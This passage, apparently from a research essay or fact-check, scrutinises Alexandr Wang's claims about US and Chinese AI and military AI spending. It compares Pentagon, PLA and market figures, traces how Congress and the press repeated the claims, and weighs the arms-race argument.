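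Wang's upper figure for the Pentagon's share was already slightly out of date when he testified. The $1.8 billion requested for AI in fiscal 2024 was about 0.21 percent of an $842 billion defence request. The journalist Jon Harper reported that the $927 million requested for fiscal 2020 was about 0.13 percent of the total. Fox News quoted Parham Eftekhari of the CyberRisk Alliance, an industry group, as saying that the fiscal 2024 increase would bring the United States close to China's reported $1.6 billion. He added that estimates of Chinese spending were unverified.

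Wang called the $1.8 billion an all-time high in his December statement. That is true only by the Pentagon's own narrow counts, since Peltier, Bloomberg Government and the CRS had all found higher totals in earlier budgets.

More recent headline figures cover autonomy and drones rather than AI, and they are much larger. For fiscal 2026, Artificial Weapons, a website and a weak source for budget data, gives $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, including AI weapons and defences against drones. This would be about 1.3 percent of that year's military budget. But ExecutiveGov, a trade publication, described a fiscal 2027 request of more than $74 billion for drones and counter-drone technology as triple the 2026 level, which implies about $25 billion for 2026. The two figures for 2026 must cover different categories of spending.

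The Pentagon requested a total of $1.5 trillion for fiscal 2027. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that $53.6 billion of it was for "autonomy, drone platforms and contested logistics", the last of which means supplying troops under attack. This is 3.6 percent of the request, well above the 1 to 2 percent that Wang attributed to the PLA. Nearly all of the increase is for one office, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. Its budget would rise from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026).

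Congress may provide far less than that. Breaking Defense (2026) noted that most of the group's money depends on reconciliation, a procedure that would let Republicans pass it without Democratic votes. The *DoW FY2027 Mandatory Funding Overview*, from the Pentagon, which now uses the name Department of War, lists $102.5 billion for "Next Generation Technology and Autonomy" within the $350 billion the department hoped to get through reconciliation.

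*Pentagon Lowers Its Sights on $1.5 Trillion Budget Request* (Rainey, 2026) reported that by the end of October 2026 officials were working on a budget closer to $1.1 trillion, because Republicans were divided. Some of the autonomy funding may survive. *Defense, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of its spending bill, lists drones among the priorities and says the bill moves nearly $69 billion of the requested one-time money into the regular budget. Even a fifth of the $53.6 billion would be about 1 percent of a $1.1 trillion budget.

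None of this shows that the United States now devotes a larger share of its military budget to AI than China does, because the new American figures include much hardware and the estimates of Chinese spending are still for 2020. But Wang's "between .1 and .2 percent" does not describe current American spending on AI and autonomy together.

The Pentagon has struggled to say what it spends on AI. OODA Loop, a technology and security site, published an account of a roundtable where David Norquist, then the department's comptroller, and other officials discussed how big a job it was just to find all the AI programmes. The article suggested that measuring total AI spending would probably require auditing the whole department first. Konaev and colleagues recommended in 2020 that the Pentagon publish clearer totals for AI and autonomy and state how far the two overlap. A single budget request for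 autonomy, drones and logistics does not separate AI from autonomy.

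## The "three times" and "Apollo" claims, and how the figures were used

In December 2023 Wang gave figures for his claim that China was spending three times as much as the US government. He told the Senate forum that China's government was on track to spend $14.75 billion on AI that year, about 2.7 times the $5.5 billion he said President Biden had requested for fiscal 2024.

### A forecast for the whole Chinese market

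The $14.75 billion includes spending by companies as well as government. *China's AI market spending to cover 10% of world total in 2023*, from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, attributes the figure to the market research firm IDC and describes it as spending in the country's AI industry. IDC's *Worldwide Spending on AI-Centric Systems Forecast to Reach $154 Billion in 2023* (2023) lists banks and retailers as the biggest buyers worldwide and puts sales and customer service tools at more than a quarter of spending. A Chinese bank's purchase of a customer service chatbot would have counted toward the total Wang gave for China's government.

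IDC expected more than half of the $154 billion to be spent in the United States, which is over $77 billion and more than five times the Chinese figure. Western Europe came second, and China, which had the slowest growth, came third. Wang had compared spending across the whole Chinese market with spending by the Pentagon alone.

His spoken version in July is easier to defend. He said that "they" were on track to spend three times as much as the US government, and "they" could mean the country. On that reading the claim isn't false, though comparing a country's spending with a government's isn't very useful. In December he wrote "its government", which is wrong.

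IDC's announcement gives no figure for purchases by the Chinese government. Those purchases would have had to make up 37 percent of the $14.75 billion market to match the American $5.5 billion, and all of it to produce Wang's ratio. Research grants and state investments in AI companies may not appear in a sales forecast, so the government's total AI spending could be higher than its share of that market.

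The American figure is also rough. Wang cited a page by the law firm Pillsbury, which lists the request agency by agency and gives no total. The request included $1.8 billion for the Pentagon, more than $1 billion each for the health and transport departments, more than $750 million for the National Science Foundation and $730 million for the Department of Energy. With small amounts for two other agencies, that comes to about $5.3 billion. Several of the figures are minimums, so $5.5 billion is a fair estimate, although the energy money was for "AI and other projects". *Congress to Increase Funds for Artificial Intelligence Capabilities in Fiscal Year 2024* (2023), by the law firm K&L Gates, put agency budgets for AI much lower, at just over $2 billion. With that figure, Wang's method would have given China a sevenfold lead.

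The United States is still far ahead in private AI investment. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts American private investment in AI at $285.9 billion in 2025, 23 times China's, which implies about $12 billion for China. These figures measure investment rather than sales, so they can't be compared directly with IDC's forecast. US government contracts and grants for AI totaled only $20.4 billion from 2013 to 2024.

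The United Nations University (UNU) points out that China's true total is probably higher, because the private figure leaves out the guidance funds through which the Chinese state invests in companies. Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in the first Trump administration, was arguing for urgency when he told Congress that in December 2025 Beijing had also set aside nearly $70 billion for its chip industry (Pottinger 2026). Even if all of that counted as a single year's AI investment, China's total would be less than a third of American private investment.

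### China's Apollo Project

The Apollo line comes from *The Future of State-Sponsored AI Research in China*, a March 2023 article in The Diplomat. In his December statement, Wang quoted two of its sentences in reverse order, joined by an ellipsis. In the original, the Apollo comparison comes first, followed by an account of how the Moon programme helped end the Cold War, and then the conclusion that AI research is too important for China to leave in private hands.

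Wang barely changed the meaning by swapping the sentences, but he changed it more by shortening the claim. The Diplomat compared state-sponsored AI research with Apollo, but Wang told the House subcommittee that "AI is China's Apollo Project", which also covers everything Chinese companies do in AI.

The article is about civilian research labs backed by Chinese cities. Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba already had AI labs, but the author thought these had fallen behind OpenAI because they were meant to raise their parent companies' profits. The state therefore set up its own labs, choosing several regional ones over a few national ones. Beijing's city government and the science ministry backed one in 2018 and another in 2020, the year Shanghai and Shenzhen also founded theirs. The author wondered whether the state would eventually merge the labs into a national system. The article gives no budget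 for any of them and doesn't mention the PLA.

Apollo was a single programme run by NASA. Congress voted on its budget, and everyone knew what would count as success. A group of city-backed labs with no common budget is a poor match for Apollo, and a market of competing companies is an even poorer one.

China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet rather than to Apollo, in an article cited by *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a critical history of the race story from the AI news site Transformer. Transformer also found no concerted effort by the Chinese government to centralise computing power, which a state project to build the most advanced AI would need.

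The analogy works better for China's ambitions and its chip industry. In 2017 China set a goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030, so there is at least a deadline. Pottinger also told Congress that in October 2025 Xi Jinping had called for "extraordinary measures" to achieve "decisive breakthroughs" in semiconductors. Making advanced chips without foreign help is a definite technical goal, and the state is spending heavily on it.

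Sam Altman of OpenAI had described Chinese AI in similar terms before Wang did. According to a New Yorker report cited by Transformer, Altman warned US intelligence officials in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to compete. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of what people can. One official later concluded that Altman's warning was a sales pitch.

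### How Congress and the press repeated the figures

Khanna had the tenfold figure before Wang spoke, but he may well have got it from Wang. Witnesses usually submit their statements in advance, and Wang had already made the claim in late 2022 in *The AI War and How to Win It*, an essay that went into the hearing record. Khanna specified that the figure referred to shares of military budgets.

Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, did not include the qualification in her question. According to the House Armed Services Committee transcript, she asked what could go wrong if China was outspending the United States by "at least 3 times, and in some cases 10 times". Kitchen answered about logistics and Wang about drone swarms and radar, and neither corrected her. According to Wang's own written figures, the PLA was spending about twice as much as the Pentagon.

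News reports had the same problem. TIME reported that China was spending "three times more than the U.S." on developing AI tools. Without the word "government", most readers would think China as a whole was spending more dollars, when IDC forecast that the United States would spend more than five times as much as China. Fox News (2023) compared government spending. It also explicitly attributed the Chinese spending to the government, which Wang had not yet done.

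Defense One's *US is losing AI edge to China, experts tell lawmakers* correctly quoted the percentages as shares of each military's budget, but then referred to "China's larger investment" in research, which a hurried reader could easily take to mean more dollars for military AI. An earlier Bloomberg report on Wang's talk at Scale's summit gave the correct dollar figures but described China's defence budget as larger than America's, when it was about a quarter of the size.

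Asian Lite, a minor outlet, converted the percentages into dollars. It reported that China spent $2.2 billion to $4.4 billion on military AI, more than the United States, which spent about $874 million. The Chinese range is roughly 1 to 2 percent of the $230 billion budget the outlet cited. The American figure seems to be the Pentagon's AI request for fiscal 2022, which was also $874 million. Applying Wang's percentages to the Pentagon's budget would have given $0.8 billion to $1.5 billion.

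Some coverage still reflects CSET's conclusion that the two militaries were spending about the same. The New York Times' *The Escalating Global A.I. Arms Race* reports that some researchers consider China's spending comparable to America's. But nobody seems to have published a direct check of Wang's spending figures. The nearest thing is Defense Daily's correction of his 22 terabytes figure. Even Transformer, in an article about how the industry exaggerates the race, repeated Wang's claim that China was spending three times more than the United States without questioning it.

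### What Wang said before and after

| Date | Occasion | Wang's claim about spending |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2022 | Essay | China ahead in dollars, and "10x" ahead relative to military budgets |
| 2023 | Scale's summit | At least $1.6 billion for the PLA, roughly $1.3 billion for the Pentagon |
| July 2023 | House subcommittee | "Three times" the US government; 1 to 2 percent against 0.1 to 0.2 percent |
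| December 2023 | Senate forum | "10x" proportionally; $14.75 billion against $5.5 billion |
| January 2025 | Letter to President Trump | China's government ahead "by about 10 times on AI implementation and adoption" |
| April 2025 | House Energy and Commerce Committee | China spends "billions per year" on AI-ready data |

The tenfold claim changed in January 2025. Albergotti (2025) reported in *Scale AI CEO to Trump* that Wang took out a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post the day after Trump's inauguration, telling the new president that "America must win the AI war". A code on the page led to a letter, published by Scale AI, in which Wang wrote that China's government "outspends our government by about 10 times" on putting AI to use. He no longer mentioned military budgets or shares, and he gave no source. As written, the new claim is about dollars, much like the one Slotkin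 had made by mistake.

Wang has also compared the two countries by AI chip production. In a 2024 ChinaTalk interview, *Scale's Alex Wang on the US-China AI Race*, he estimated that Huawei was making about 100,000 AI chips a quarter and Nvidia about a million, which would give the United States a tenfold lead. He said Americans should worry once the ratio fell to three to one.

Six weeks after the advertisement, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) made a more cautious argument in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They warned that destabilising advances in AI could raise the odds of a war between great powers. Their abstract is about deterrence and does not rely on spending ratios. According to Fortune (2025), they thought that treating AI like the Manhattan Project could backfire, and they proposed deterrence, transparency and international cooperation. Someone can believe both that America must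 win and that a reckless sprint would be dangerous, but the advertisement made only the first claim.

The April 2025 testimony has a mistake much like the one about the Chinese market. Wang (2025) told the committee that the PLA had issued 81 contracts to companies making large language models in the first half of 2024. His footnote cites a South China Morning Post story about AI adoption in China's public sector, which includes far more than the army. He repeated the PLA figure in May at a think-tank event (CSIS, *Scale AI's Alexandr Wang on Securing U.S. AI Leadership*, 2025), where he also said that people had thought his views "quite hawkish" in 2022 and 2023 and that those views were now fairly mainstream.

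### The argument for an arms race

People usually cite the figures to argue, roughly, that China spends more on AI than the United States, that spending brings advantage, and that the United States must therefore spend more.

China spends more on military AI than the United States only as a share of its military budget. In dollars, the two militaries spent about the same in 2020, or the United States spent more if drones are counted on both sides. American private investment in AI is many times China's. Civilian government spending is harder to compare because there is no good Chinese total.

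It is also unclear how much advantage the money buys. Stanford HAI (2026) found that the best American model led by only 2.7 percent in March 2026, and that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 had briefly matched the top American model a year earlier. Wang told the CSIS audience that Chinese labs had reached the frontier with far less computing power, and concluded that computing power alone would not decide who wins. If 23 times as much private investment gives the United States a lead of only 2.7 percent, a threefold Chinese lead in government spending, if it existed, would not be a great cause for alarm.

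A defender of Wang could reasonably reply that most private money pays for commercial products, and that benchmark scores don't determine who wins wars. But then the important question is how much AI the armed forces use, and spending is a poor measure of that.

Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who writes about autonomous weapons, made this point in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez. He rejected the idea of a spending arms race, noting that AI is only about 1 percent of the Pentagon's budget, and instead described an "adoption competition" between military organisations. (His 1 percent is already within the range Wang gave for the PLA.) The Cipher Brief similarly warned that a three-month lead in AI models could vanish if the other side was better at using them in operations. Wang largely agrees. He told ChinaTalk that AI was spreading through national security agencies "incredibly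 slowly", and he blamed aversion to risk and slow budgeting and procurement, which a bigger budget wouldn't necessarily fix.

Even if China did spend more, and spending did bring advantage, a ratio of shares would be a bad guide to how much the United States should spend. In his 2022 essay, Wang called for multiplying American investment in military AI by ten. On his own figures, the Pentagon would then have spent the same share of its budget as the PLA, or slightly more, but about five times as many dollars. He also wanted to shift a quarter of the defence budget to "AI-enabled capabilities" by 2032. A quarter of the 2020 budget was $173 billion, almost as much as China's entire official defence budget that year.

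His requests to the Senate forum were much smaller: $500 million for preparing government data, $100 million for testing AI, and $200 million for using it in each of the military services. Congress could judge these requests by what the money would buy, regardless of what China was spending, but it would also have to consider that Scale sells some of these things.

The best case for urgency doesn't depend on the spending ratios. Pottinger told Congress that in April 2025 Xi had instructed the Politburo to "face up to the gap" in core AI technologies. That was an admission that China was behind, but a rival that knows this and has plenty of money may not stay behind. Bob Work, a former deputy defence secretary, told reporters that the United States had always been able to outspend its competitors, and that China could outspend it "if they choose to do so". Wang argued at CSIS that AI systems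 improve so quickly, and build on their own gains so much, that the race might have a single winner. If he is right, matching China's spending would be little comfort. That is far from certain, given how often Chinese and American models have traded places since early 2025.

Critics think talk of a race is itself dangerous. Researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the idea of a race to decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction" and worries that it could become self-fulfilling. Samm Sacks of New America, a Washington think tank, told Transformer it was an open secret that attaching the word China to a proposal gets it done. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace argued that Chinese leaders treat AI as a tool for economic, political and social goals, and that American policymakers have an increasingly unrealistic picture of what China wants.

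These critics are mostly writing about a race to build AGI. China's main AI plan does not mention AGI, but that is weak evidence about what the PLA is buying, and the procurement notices are good evidence that it wants drone swarms and targeting software. The critics are more convincing about how each side reacts to the other. Sacks was at an AI conference in Shanghai in the summer of 2025 when the White House published a plan that opened by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant pointed out that this made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules. That is only one person's remark, but the harm it describes is real, and inflated spending figures could add to it.
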